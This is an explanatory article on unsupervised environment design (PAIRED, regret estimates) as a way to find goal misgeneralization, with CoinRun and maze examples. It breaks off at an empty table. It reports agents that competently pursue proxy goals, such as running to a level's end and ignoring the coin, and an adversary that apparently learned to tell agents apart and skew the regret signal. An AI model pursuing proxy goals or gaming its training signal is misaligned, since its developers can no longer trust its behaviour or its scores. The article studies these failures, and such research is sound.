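# Unsupervised environment design as a search for environments where agents fail

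## Levels, regret and two ways for an agent to fail

Unsupervised environment design (UED) is a family of methods for training artificial agents in simulated worlds such as mazes and video games. An algorithm sets the world's free parameters, such as the positions of a maze's walls, in response to how the agent is doing. Most versions look for settings in which the agent does badly and train it there. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the approach and formally defined it in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. They wanted to spare developers from specifying training environments by hand, which is slow and easily misses cases. The aim has stayed much the same. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, describe it as better generalization, meaning good performance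 in environments the agent never encountered in training.

Unsupervised environment design (UED) searches for environments where an agent fails, and it might also help AI safety researchers find out which goal a trained agent has picked up. They usually do this by hand, changing one thing in the environment and watching whether the agent's behaviour changes. Whether UED can take over this work depends on what the work involves and which failures the search finds. A small maze can illustrate both.

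### A mouse, a maze and some cheese

Suppose a mouse is in a five-by-five grid with some walls and a piece of cheese. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), sets out the standard vocabulary for such problems. The mouse is the agent, the part that learns and decides, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the mouse observes the grid and moves one square. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into moves, and in modern work this is usually a neural network. After each move the environment gives the mouse a reward, which is 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for anything else. An episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or runs out of time, and the return is the sum of the rewards in that episode. Training shifts the policy towards moves that raise the return.

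Most researchers also discount later rewards, so that a short route earns more than a detour. We leave out discounting here to keep the arithmetic easy, so the return is either 1 or 0, and a mouse's expected return in a maze is its success rate there.

A level is a maze with every wall, the mouse and the cheese in place. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that policies trained on a single level do badly after even slight adjustments to the environment, so researchers train on many levels. The designer supplies an underspecified environment, which fixes the rules of the maze and leaves some parameters open, instead of drawing each level. The level space is every level those parameters can express. Even a five-by-five grid has about five billion levels: there are 25 squares for the mouse, 24 remaining for the cheese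 and 23 more that may or may not hold a wall, which gives 25 × 24 × 2²³. In many of these levels, the walls cut the mouse off from the cheese.

How the designer exposes the parameters affects what an experimenter can test. In Procgen, a widely used suite of arcade-style games from OpenAI, a single number called the seed determines the whole level, and the usual protocol is to train on 200 seeds and test on the full range. This works for measuring generalization, but not for finding out whether the position of the cheese matters, because a new seed changes the walls as well. Kirk and colleagues argue that purely seed-driven environments limit the precision of research for this sort of reason. They recommend adding controllable factors, which are features of a level that an experimenter can vary individually, such as the position of the cheese or the size of the maze.

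### Who picks the levels

The simplest way to set the open parameters is at random. Domain randomization trains an agent on levels drawn from a fixed random distribution, regardless of what the agent can already do. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used it to train a vision network that locates objects on a table for a robot arm. For each simulated training image, they randomized the number and shape of distracting objects, the textures of everything in view, the lights, the camera position and the image noise. Although the scenes were unrealistic, the network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average.

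But people wrote that list of factors and decided what to leave off it. Tobin and colleagues kept the height of the table fixed, because the task would have been much harder with a single camera image and unknown geometry. Nothing in training could therefore discourage their network from relying on that height.

UED replaces random sampling of levels with a procedure that can respond to the agent. Dennis and colleagues define an environment-design method as a function from the agent's current policy to a distribution over parameter settings. Domain randomization is the trivial case in which the distribution is always the same. Any other method needs a score that ranks levels for the current agent.

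A low return looks like the natural score and turns out to be a bad one, because the lowest returns come from mazes in which the cheese sits behind a solid wall, and no mouse learns anything there. Regret avoids this. It is the best return achievable in a level minus the return that the agent gets there. Take a maze that a perfect mouse always solves and a mouse that reaches the cheese in three tries out of ten:

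regret = 1 − 0.3 = 0.7

In the maze with the walled-off cheese, regret is 0 − 0 = 0, so a search for high regret does not favor that maze.

Calculating regret requires knowing the best achievable return, which nobody knows in environments much richer than a small maze. Working methods instead estimate regret from the agent's own experience or from a second agent's. According to Mead and colleagues (January 2026), the estimates in use fail to identify challenging levels, and the problem gets worse as the environment grows.

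### The lost mouse and the corner mouse

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on Procgen's maze game, where the walls differ from level to level and the cheese normally turns up anywhere. They put the cheese in the top-right corner of every training level, and the agent learned to solve the mazes. When they then put the cheese in random places, the agent ignored it and went to the top-right corner.

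A clumsier mouse wanders into a dead end and stays there until time runs out. Like the corner mouse, it gets a return of 0, and if the maze is solvable, both have a regret of 1. But the clumsy mouse fails because it can't find its way to the cheese, while the corner mouse navigates an unfamiliar maze very well but goes to the corner instead of the cheese.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) traces this distinction to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In 2018 he separated benign generalization failures, in which an agent does not behave capably in a new situation, from malign ones, in which it behaves capably but pursues an unintended objective. The benign kind is a capability failure, and the malign kind is now called goal misgeneralization, a term that Langosco and colleagues took from *Goal Misgeneralization*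 (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). The term is now used well beyond gridworlds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists goal misgeneralization among the ways an AI model can become misaligned with its developers' intentions.

The true goal is what the designer rewards, in this case reaching the cheese. A proxy goal is a different aim that earns almost the same reward in training, in this case reaching the corner. The reward contains no mistake. "The agent always learns to maximize its reward," Sutton and Barto write in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, and the corner mouse does that on the training levels. But those levels give no evidence about which aim it should have learned. Which one it learns depends on what the network and the training algorithm pick up most easily, and Langosco and colleagues expect that to be a proxy whenever the proxy is simpler or earns reward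 more often.

The two failures are worth separating because in most environments they don't both give a return of 0. Shah and colleagues studied an agent in a three-dimensional world that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. During training, a partner bot visits the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that does nothing or acts at random usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1. When they replaced the partner with one that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another, even though the penalties were visible in its observations. A skilled agent with the wrong goal can therefore earn far less than random behaviour would, whereas a lost agent mostly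 wastes time.

Capability failures and goal misgeneralization are harder to tell apart than the mouse examples suggest. Langosco and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization when an agent acts as if it were pursuing some goal and gets a low reward. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they provisionally take to mean that it could do the task after a little more tuning. If the cheese is behind a type of door that the corner mouse has never learned to open, the mouse's trip to the corner is goal misgeneralization under the looser definition but a capability failure under the stricter one.

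In a small enough environment, behaviour alone can distinguish an agent pursuing the wrong goal from one with no goal. Langosco and colleagues generated example paths on a grid, including one that heads for the square where the goal used to be and one that replays a memorized route and moves at random once the start has changed. For each path, they computed how well it fit two explanations: the agent was heading for a particular square, or it had no goal. The goal-directed explanation got a probability of 0.9999 for the path to the old goal square and about 0.07 for the replayed route, which got stuck. They had to treat every accessible square as a possible goal. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, where it is also hard to say which goals to include.

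### The loop that people run by hand

The corner mouse never fails in training, so researchers have to look for its fault deliberately. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* suggests training an agent where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, then testing it in environments where those objectives call for different behaviour. In practice this becomes a loop. Researchers train an agent, then run a probe, in which they change a factor and see whether the agent's behaviour follows it. If the factor turns out to have misled the agent, they randomize it in the training levels and train again.

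Langosco and colleagues applied this loop to the maze. They let the cheese appear anywhere within a region at the top-right corner and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. Agents trained on larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, another Procgen game, randomizing the misleading factor in just 2% of the training levels helped a great deal. The amount of randomization needed therefore differs from case to case, and the only way to learn whether it was enough is to probe again.

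The probe itself is really four jobs, and a person who does them all in one afternoon may not notice that they are separate.

One is to choose which factors to vary. Moving the cheese seems obvious in hindsight, but the factor that matters need not be an object's position. Shah and colleagues built a grid game in which agents earn reward for apples, lose reward when monsters hit them, and can pick up shields. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them. In 200-step episodes, they destroyed the monsters but kept gathering shields at the expense of apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this. A tester who only thought of moving things around the grid could easily have missed that episode length was the misleading factor.

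The tester also has to search the levels that the chosen factors allow for one where the agent fails. Many changed levels don't expose the failure. If the cheese moves to a square on its usual route, a mouse that always heads for the corner still runs into the cheese by accident and collects the reward. The tester needs a level where heading for the corner makes the mouse miss the cheese.

Then the tester has to identify the kind of failure. The tester can't tell from the return alone, since the two mice failed in different ways and both got zero. It helps to watch the mouse's path. It also helps to run a control, in which the tester moves the cheese back to the corner, leaves the walls as they are, and checks whether the mouse can reach it.

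It is still hard to identify the feature that the agent tracks. Langosco and colleagues note that objectives other than the ones they propose might explain the behaviour they saw equally well. A mouse that ends up in the top-right corner may be heading for the corner, for a fixed spot on the screen that happened to be the corner in the training mazes, or just up and right whenever the walls permit. A maze of a different size would separate the corner from the fixed spot, but someone has to suspect the difference before building that maze.

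UED, as Dennis and colleagues define it, leaves the choice of open parameters to the designer and automates the selection of levels within them. This raises the question of whether such a search can replace the person who runs the probe or only take over the job of finding failing levels. It is also unclear whether the search will find the corner mouse or the clumsy one. There is a good argument that it will find the corner mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that an agent that neglects the true goal has high regret in the levels where this lowers its return, so a search for high regret should lead to those levels. Domain randomization does not favor them. If the cheese leaves the corner in one level out of a thousand, the corner mouse loses at most a thousandth of its average return, so training does very little to correct it. But every solvable maze in which a clumsy mouse gets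 lost also has high regret, and in a space of five billion levels there may be far more of these mazes than levels that expose the corner mouse.

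## CoinRun: finding the wrong goal by hand

CoinRun is a standard example of goal misgeneralization. People carried out every step of finding the failure themselves, which makes it a good comparison for an automated search. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game to measure how well agents handle levels they have never seen. It is a platform game viewed from the side. The character starts on the far left, with fixed and moving obstacles between it and a single coin on the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character. The episode ends when the character dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. Collecting the coin is the only source of reward.

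CoinRun generates its levels from 2³² seeds, or about four billion. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new levels from the same generator. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on the new levels than on their training levels, and there was still a gap at 16,000. Researchers at the time commonly tested agents on the same environments they had trained on, so this was a demanding test of skill. But it could not show which goal an agent had learned, because the generator put the coin on the far right in both training and test levels. An agent that has learned to get the coin and one that has learned to reach the right-hand end can therefore behave identically in all four billion levels.

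### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end. The agent saw only pixels and learned to get past the obstacles to the end of the level. They then changed the generator to put the coin in a random reachable place and tested the agent without further training. It generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end, avoiding obstacles as competently as before. Agents trained with different random seeds did the same.

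The researchers classified failures by how each run ended. They called it a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck without reaching the coin or the end of the level, and goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin but reached the end. They measured capability failures on levels like the ones in training and goal misgeneralization on levels with randomly placed coins. Their slides for a 2022 conference talk give an example of a capability failure in the same game, which they produced by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives.

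This way of sorting runs is quick and mostly convincing, but it only checks that the agent can finish levels in general, not whether it could have reached the particular coin it missed. A coin on a high ledge may require a jump the agent never had to make in training, so some of those misses might count as capability failures under Shah and colleagues' stricter definition.

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, each with a larger share of levels in which the coin was in a random place. A share of 2%, or about 2,000 levels out of 100,000, greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) first published the experiment, and a commenter, adamShimi, noted at the time that the 2% share had cut these failures to about a third.

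The same commenter noticed that capability failures became more common as coins moved more often. He guessed that the agents had learned that running right was not always enough, but weren't yet skilled enough to do anything more complicated. The experiment doesn't test this. If he is right, someone who looked only at total failures would underestimate how much the agents' goal had improved.

Shah and colleagues replicated the result with a different training algorithm and a network with memory, which the original agent lacked. They varied how far the coin could move instead of how often it moved. Their version of the game places the coin at a chosen percentage of the level's length, in steps of 10%, and drops it until it lands on something solid. Agents trained with the coin always at the end learned to run to the end, while agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the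 level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. These results are averages over ten training runs, with 1,000 test episodes for each.

The two remedies place the coin differently. With a 2% share, nearly every coin is at the end of the level, but the few exceptions can be anywhere. In the replication, coins are often short of the end but never far from it. Both worked well, which suggests that an agent does not need to see the coin everywhere, as long as it sees enough levels in which running to the end is a poor way to get it. But small regions were not enough in the cheese maze, which is a reason not to rely on this too much.

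Both remedies are also ordinary domain randomization of a single factor, the coin's position. Once someone had chosen to vary that factor, sampling levels at random was enough.

### Why the success rate misleads

An agent that runs and jumps to the right will reach many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, measured how often this happens. They trained a standard agent for the same number of steps and on the same number of levels as Langosco and colleagues, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. Someone who knew only this number could reasonably conclude that the agent was pursuing the coin but often failing to reach it.

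Armstrong and colleagues compared the trained agent with a baseline that involves no learning. The baseline switches randomly among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels, 3.63 percentage points below the trained agent.

With 50,000 levels, chance would typically shift a rate like this by only about 0.2 points, so the advantage is probably real. But it doesn't show that the agent is pursuing the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the agent just got better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. A character that survives longer passes more coins. When they watched the agent play, it kept moving to the right after passing the coin. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin lay in plain view behind the agent.

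This baseline differs from the trained agent in skill as well as in goal, so the 3.63 points could come partly from each. A cleaner comparison keeps the trained agent and makes the coin invisible. Shah and colleagues did this and found that their original agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin, so it had been hitting coins by accident.

Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin to estimate how often an agent that ignored the coin would collect it, with a slightly different result. Even the agent that had always found the coin at the end of the level showed less goal misgeneralization than this baseline implies, so it may have had a weak tendency to go for the coin. They do not explain why. The choice of baseline affects the score, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that their score is quite different from the earlier one. They report that an author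 of the earlier study confirmed using a different baseline.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained an agent that does go back for the coin. Their proprietary algorithm compared images from training with images from 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without any reward information from the new levels. It produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person could then pick the right one by looking at two pictures. The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. The agents with the right and wrong goals were only about 13 points apart, and differences in skill can easily produce a gap of that size.

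Regret has the same weakness, as it did with the two mice. Suppose a perfect player could collect every coin in the test, and each coin is worth 1. The standard agent's average regret is then:

1 − 0.5913 ≈ 0.41

An agent that always heads for the coin but dies on the way in 41% of levels has the same average regret. Someone has to watch the two agents play, or hide the coin from them, to tell them apart.

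### What the researchers knew beforehand

Of the four jobs in a probe, UED is mainly meant to help with finding levels where the agent fails. In CoinRun, this was the easiest job. Once the coin could move, placing it at random was enough, because the standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested missed it in about two levels out of five. An algorithm that searched for the worst levels would have saved very little work. Such an algorithm is more useful when few levels reveal the failure, as can be the case in the later mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, where the cheese leaves its usual corner in only a fraction of the levels.

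Langosco and colleagues could easily identify the kind of failure because they had already named the proxy, reaching the end of the level, and made it part of their rule for counting goal misgeneralization. An agent that had instead learned to climb to the highest platform and stay there would reach neither the coin nor the end. Under that rule, it would be classed as stuck and counted as a capability failure, even though it was competently pursuing a strange goal.

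An alternative to sorting a policy's runs is to read the policy itself. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trained a small decision tree as the policy in a grid world where the goal and the lava never moved. The tree showed that the agent had learned only to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck, which is closer to a capability failure than to the competent pursuit of a wrong goal.

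Working out which feature the CoinRun agent tracked took more ingenuity. The agent might have been moving right or heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, and both explanations fit its behaviour equally well. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the character could pass through that wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" is the better description.

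They also examined the critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. The critic helps to train the policy but does not choose actions. Its estimates were highest when the character was just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. So the critic and the policy had learned different proxies. The training reward did not reveal this because the wall, the coin and the right-hand end were all in the same place.

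Interpreting an agent's network does not remove the need to test the agent on changed levels. An earlier interpretability study of an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels had suggested that the agent valued the coin, but jbkjr and Langosco point out that the policy ignores the coin once it is moved. In a comment on their post, Jacob Hilton, who co-wrote the earlier study, agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level. He also noticed that their interpretability experiments had combined a model from the original CoinRun with test levels from the slightly different Procgen version. They had meant to change only the coin's position but had also changed the look of the game. This probably doesn't affect the main finding.

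CoinRun gives the least guidance on choosing the factor, because the researchers suspected the proxy before they tested for it. The idea of staging such a failure was already circulating. In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Hubinger gives as one motive that a clear demonstration could help persuade people that the problem is real. According to the contributions section of the paper by Langosco and colleagues, two of them independently proposed demonstrating goal misgeneralization, and a third, Lee Sharkey, suggested the Procgen games and came up with the CoinRun demonstration. Cobbe and colleagues had already mentioned the coin's fixed position in their description of the game. The experiment was a good test of a specific suspicion, but it did not search through all the things that might have misled the agent.

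This limits what UED could have done with the original game. Its four billion levels include plenty in which an agent might die, but none in which it can run past the coin to the end. A search over seeds would have found only capability failures, however good its regret estimate. Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues both had to modify the game before the coin could move, and by doing so they had already chosen which factor to vary. The algorithm from Armstrong and colleagues did produce the two candidate goals, but from levels in which people had already moved the coin.

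These demonstrations also don't show how often a fixed feature of training leads to a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice. They want researchers to vary the features that stay fixed in training and estimate what fraction of them lead to goal misgeneralization. That would be much closer to a real search, but it would be hard to finish because the list of fixed features has no obvious end. In one of their hypothetical examples, an AI scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic learns to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings where its user prefers them, and nobody notices until the user wants a video call.

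Their agent that follows its partner around the coloured spheres is a partial exception, since they did not design it to fail. Another team had trained it to learn from a demonstrator, and also suggested fixing the fault by training it with a wider range of partners. But the fault only appears when its partner visits the spheres in the wrong order, and somebody had to think of building such a partner.

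## PAIRED: an adversary that builds mazes

In CoinRun, people decided that the coin could move, and it was then placed at random. Along with their definition of UED, Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), in which a neural network places things instead. People still decide what a level can contain, but the network learns where to put things from the scores of two agents that play its levels.

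### One round of training

PAIRED trains three networks together from scratch. The protagonist is the agent the designer wants. The antagonist is a second agent with the same task, and its score stands in for the best achievable return. The adversary builds the levels.

In the main experiments, a level is a maze of 13 by 13 squares with a wall around the edge. The adversary starts from an empty grid and places one object per step. It places the agent first, then the goal, then spends 50 steps placing walls. At each step its input is the unfinished maze, the step number and a list of random numbers. The random numbers let it build a different maze each time. Choosing an occupied square for a wall has no effect, so a maze can have fewer than 50 wall pieces.

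Both agents then play the finished maze several times. They observe only a five-by-five patch of squares and the direction they are facing, so they have to explore and remember where they have been. An agent that reaches the goal after M steps, out of a maximum of T, earns

reward = 1 − 0.9 × M/T

and an agent that never gets there earns 0. The training program then compares the two agents:

regret estimate = antagonist's best return − protagonist's average return

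The adversary receives this estimate as its reward. In the basic algorithm, the antagonist does too, and the protagonist receives its negative. Dennis and colleagues also tried training both agents on the ordinary maze reward, and those agents learned to solve longer mazes. They suspect that regret is a noisy reward for an agent because it depends partly on how the other agent happened to play. However, the agents in their transfer tests trained on regret. After each round, all three networks update and the adversary builds new mazes.

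### Three mazes and three ways to choose

Suppose that both agents play three mazes four times each, with a limit of 250 steps. In the easy maze, the antagonist's best run takes 25 steps and the protagonist always takes 50. In the hard maze, the antagonist's best run takes 75 steps, while the protagonist reaches the goal once, in 100 steps, and fails three times. In the impossible maze, walls surround the goal. Leaving out discounting, the returns are:

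| Maze | Antagonist's best return | Protagonist's average return | Regret estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Hard but solvable | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Domain randomization produces each of these kinds of maze as often as it turns up by chance. An adversary that minimizes the protagonist's return picks the impossible maze, whereas the PAIRED adversary picks the hard one.

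Dennis and colleagues link these three choices to classic rules for decisions under ignorance, in which someone knows what could happen but not how likely it is. Here the level is unknown, and the decision is which policy to adopt. Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats all levels as equally likely and picks the policy with the best average return, as domain randomization does. Abraham Wald's maximin rule picks the policy whose worst return is highest, which corresponds to training against a return-minimizing adversary. Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, which PAIRED is designed to approximate, picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

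Maximin and minimax regret can select very different policies, as two examples from the paper's appendix show. In one example with two levels, the first policy gets 0 in both, while the second gets 100 in one and −1 in the other. Maximin selects the first policy because its worst return is higher. Minimax regret selects the second because its largest regret is only 1, compared with 100 for the first.

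The other example has five levels. A steady policy scores 75 in all of them. Five risky policies each score 100 in four levels and 0 in the other, and each fails in a different level. A risky policy averages 80, so Laplace's rule selects it over the steady one. Its largest regret is 100, compared with 25 for the steady policy, so minimax regret selects the steady policy. Averaging would still select a risky policy if the levels had different probabilities, because at least one risky policy always averages 80 or more.

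### What a high score means

The estimate uses the antagonist's best run to reduce noise and reward the adversary for levels that are difficult but possible. If the antagonist had solved the hard maze only once in four tries, its average return would have been about 0.18. The protagonist's was 0.16, so comparing averages would have given the adversary almost no reward for the maze.

A reviewer of Dennis and colleagues' NeurIPS paper objected that there is little reason to expect the antagonist to be better than the protagonist, so the regret estimates would be systematically wrong. The objection is fair, but in a maze the antagonist's best run can't beat the best achievable return, so apart from noise in the protagonist's average, the estimate can be too low but not too high. A high estimate is therefore good evidence that the protagonist could do better in that maze, while a low one is much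 weaker evidence that it is doing well, since the antagonist may have failed too.

The bonus for speed also affects which mazes the adversary favors. In *PAIRED*, a post on Google's research blog, Jaques and Dennis (2021) imagine a perfect antagonist and a protagonist that always scores zero. Regret then equals the antagonist's return, which is higher in mazes with shorter routes. With a limit of 250 steps, regret is 0.91 in a maze that takes 25 steps and 0.55 in one that takes 125. The adversary therefore does best with the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the adversary has to find a slightly harder one, so the difficulty rises during training.

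The speed bonus might help a search for wrong goals, because it could give the corner mouse's failures somewhat higher scores than a clumsy mouse's. The corner mouse runs past cheese that is only a few steps away, where an antagonist that went for the cheese would score almost 1. A clumsy mouse that has learned the basics fails mainly on longer routes, where even a perfect run earns less. But early in training a clumsy mouse fails everywhere, and the advantage disappears if the antagonist also heads for the corner. Dennis and colleagues did not test any of this.

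### What the theorems guarantee

The paper's success-or-failure theorem explains why minimax regret is a sensible target. It assumes that every return counts as either a success or a failure, and that returns within each group differ by less than the gap between the lowest success and the highest failure. It also assumes that a single policy can succeed in every level where success is possible. Under these assumptions, any policy that minimizes the largest regret also succeeds in all of those levels.

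A policy that succeeds in every solvable level has a regret of at most the spread among successes in those levels, and at most the spread among failures in unsolvable levels. Both spreads are smaller than the gap between successes and failures, so the policy's largest regret is also smaller than the gap. A policy that fails in even one solvable level has a regret of at least the whole gap there, so it can't be the policy that minimizes the largest regret.

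For a mouse that gets 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, the gap is 1 and the spread is 0, so the theorem applies. It rules out the corner mouse if the level space includes mazes with the cheese elsewhere. It would not rule out the agent that runs to the right in the original CoinRun, where the coin never moves.

The maze reward in the PAIRED experiments doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. A success earns between 0.1 and nearly 1, and a failure earns 0, so rewards for success vary by about 0.9, while the gap between the lowest of them and failure is only 0.1. A policy that gives up on the longest mazes could therefore have a lower maximum regret than one that solves every maze slowly.

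The equilibrium theorem gives conditions under which the protagonist's policy is a minimax regret policy. It assumes that the three networks are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none can do better by changing only its own behaviour, and that the antagonist and the adversary could not do better even by changing together. To prove the theorem, Dennis and colleagues treat the antagonist and the adversary as a single player. That player gains exactly what the protagonist loses, so the game is zero-sum and the standard minimax theorem gives the result.

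Without the assumption that the adversary and antagonist can change together, training can get stuck with a useless protagonist. Suppose the adversary builds only impossible mazes and both agents stand still in every maze. The antagonist can't reach a goal behind a solid wall, and the adversary can't find a maze that a motionless antagonist solves. No player gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. To escape it, the adversary would have to build a solvable maze at the same time as the antagonist learned to solve it.

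Without this assumption, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every level, which is true even if neither agent moves. At equilibrium the estimate can't be positive, because the protagonist could copy the antagonist and bring it down to zero. If it were positive in some other level, the adversary would switch to that level.

Something like this trap appeared in an alternative design, where the adversary went through the grid square by square and chose whether to place the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The protagonist then learned to solve mazes with an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 in the standard design. Dennis and colleagues think that an untrained adversary in this design builds mostly impossible mazes, so the agents can't learn and the adversary gets no useful signal. They advise designers to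 make sure that even a randomly acting adversary can produce solvable levels, which means people still have to do some environment design before the search can start.

A second reviewer of the paper by Dennis and colleagues asked how often the adversary and the antagonist coordinate, and what training conditions this requires. The published experiments answer this only partly. They include two versions of PAIRED in which no agent is permanently the antagonist. One compares two agents and treats whichever does better as the antagonist, and the other does the same with a larger population. Both versions beat the return-minimizing adversary and domain randomization on complex test mazes but did worse than standard PAIRED. This fits the idea that coordination helps, although changing the antagonist's role also changes the regret estimate.

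Neither theorem shows that training will reach an equilibrium. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge.

### Mazes and a hopping robot

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomization and with a return-minimizing adversary, which they made by removing the antagonist. Only PAIRED kept producing solvable mazes with longer and longer routes, and its protagonists learned to solve longer mazes than the other agents did.

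They then tested the agents without further training on layouts that were not part of the training set. Each method had five training runs with different random seeds, and each resulting agent had ten trials per layout. The two hardest layouts, Labyrinth and Maze, were designs by a person and had long, winding routes:

| Layout | PAIRED | Return-minimizing adversary | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
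| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

These are small samples. The 18% is 9 successes out of 50, which could all have come from a single good training run. The researchers had also chosen their training settings using validation layouts that included a different labyrinth and a different maze.

A bigger problem with the comparison to domain randomization is that the original baseline could place only 25 walls, while the PAIRED adversary could place 50, as *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out. When both had 50, PAIRED did worse than domain randomization, because random mazes with that many walls were already complex enough to train a robust agent. With 25 walls each, the average returns in Labyrinth were 0.3 for PAIRED and 0.2 for domain randomization, a difference no larger than the uncertainty. In another test,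 a large corridor, PAIRED averaged 0.3 and domain randomization 0.7. Michael Dennis was a lead author of both this paper and the original PAIRED paper.

The other main experiment used a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The adversary applied extra turning forces to the robot's joints at every time step instead of building a layout. The researchers first trained the agents for 100 iterations without an adversary, then raised the adversary's strength from a tenth of the robot's own strength to equal strength over 300 iterations. At full strength, the return-minimizing adversary made the task impossible, and the agent's reward fell to zero and stayed there. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible. When the researchers changed the robot's mass and the friction after training, the PAIRED agent performed better.

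*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising behaviour in AI systems, describes an earlier attempt at this kind of task that failed. The adversary could change a joint's resistance during an episode, and it appeared to tell the two agents apart, applying stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. The researchers never fully established how it told them apart, but the agents may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's current state revealed which one was in control.

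The regret estimate was then high for a reason that had little to do with the protagonist's weaknesses. It is a fair measure only if both agents face the same level. In the published hopper experiment, the adversary observes only the time step and both agents receive the same forces, so it cannot make the task easier for one of them. It cannot do so in the maze experiments either, because it finishes each maze before either agent enters.

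In their broader impact statement, Dennis and colleagues already hoped that UED could help with "detecting troublesome cases before they appear in deployment settings", but they measured skill. In the mazes, they counted walls, measured routes and recorded how often agents reached the goal. The adversary could put the goal on any free square during training, so the researchers had not set up a proxy, such as the top-right corner, that agents could learn to seek instead. They also did not report where agents went when they missed the goal. An agent that fails in Labyrinth most likely got lost, but the success rate alone can't confirm this.

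Even with a proxy, a person would have to run probes on the mazes where the protagonist failed, because the adversary's mazes usually differ in many ways at once.

### Why the adversary gets stuck

Later researchers found PAIRED hard to train even for its original purpose. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trace much of the trouble to the adversary's difficulty in learning. It has to make dozens of choices before it gets a single score for the whole maze, and it can't tell from that score which choices helped. Both agents also keep changing, so a maze that scored well earlier in training may score badly later.

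One result is entropy collapse. The adversary's entropy, which measures how varied its choices are, often dropped early in training, and the adversary then kept building a narrow range of levels. In the maze experiments these were often nearly empty grids, which taught the protagonist little about navigation. This fault is even more serious when the adversary is used to look for failures than when it is used for training, because a search that keeps returning to a few designs can miss every other kind of failure.

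The protagonist can also fall behind and never recover. In a car racing game, the adversary sets up to 12 points that define the shape of a closed track. Early in training, it found tracks that favored the antagonist, and the protagonist stopped improving. The tracks then became simpler, but after five million training steps the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist drove easily. The search for failures partly worked, because the adversary found very simple tracks on which the protagonist failed. But the protagonist failed because it lacked skill, and the bad sequence of training tracks was probably part of the cause.

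Mediratta and colleagues tried three remedies. They added an entropy bonus, which rewards the networks for varied choices. They used behavioural cloning to train the protagonist to imitate the antagonist's actions and, in some versions, to train the antagonist to imitate the protagonist's. They also replaced the learned adversary with a program that randomly edits stored levels, while still using the two agents to estimate regret.

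The table gives average success rates on 12 test mazes and average returns on 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits. For each task, it compares the best version that kept a learned adversary with two methods that reuse stored levels, robust PLR (a variant of prioritized level replay) and ACCEL (which also edits the levels).

| Training task | Original PAIRED | Best version with a learned adversary | Competitor |
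|---|---|---|---|
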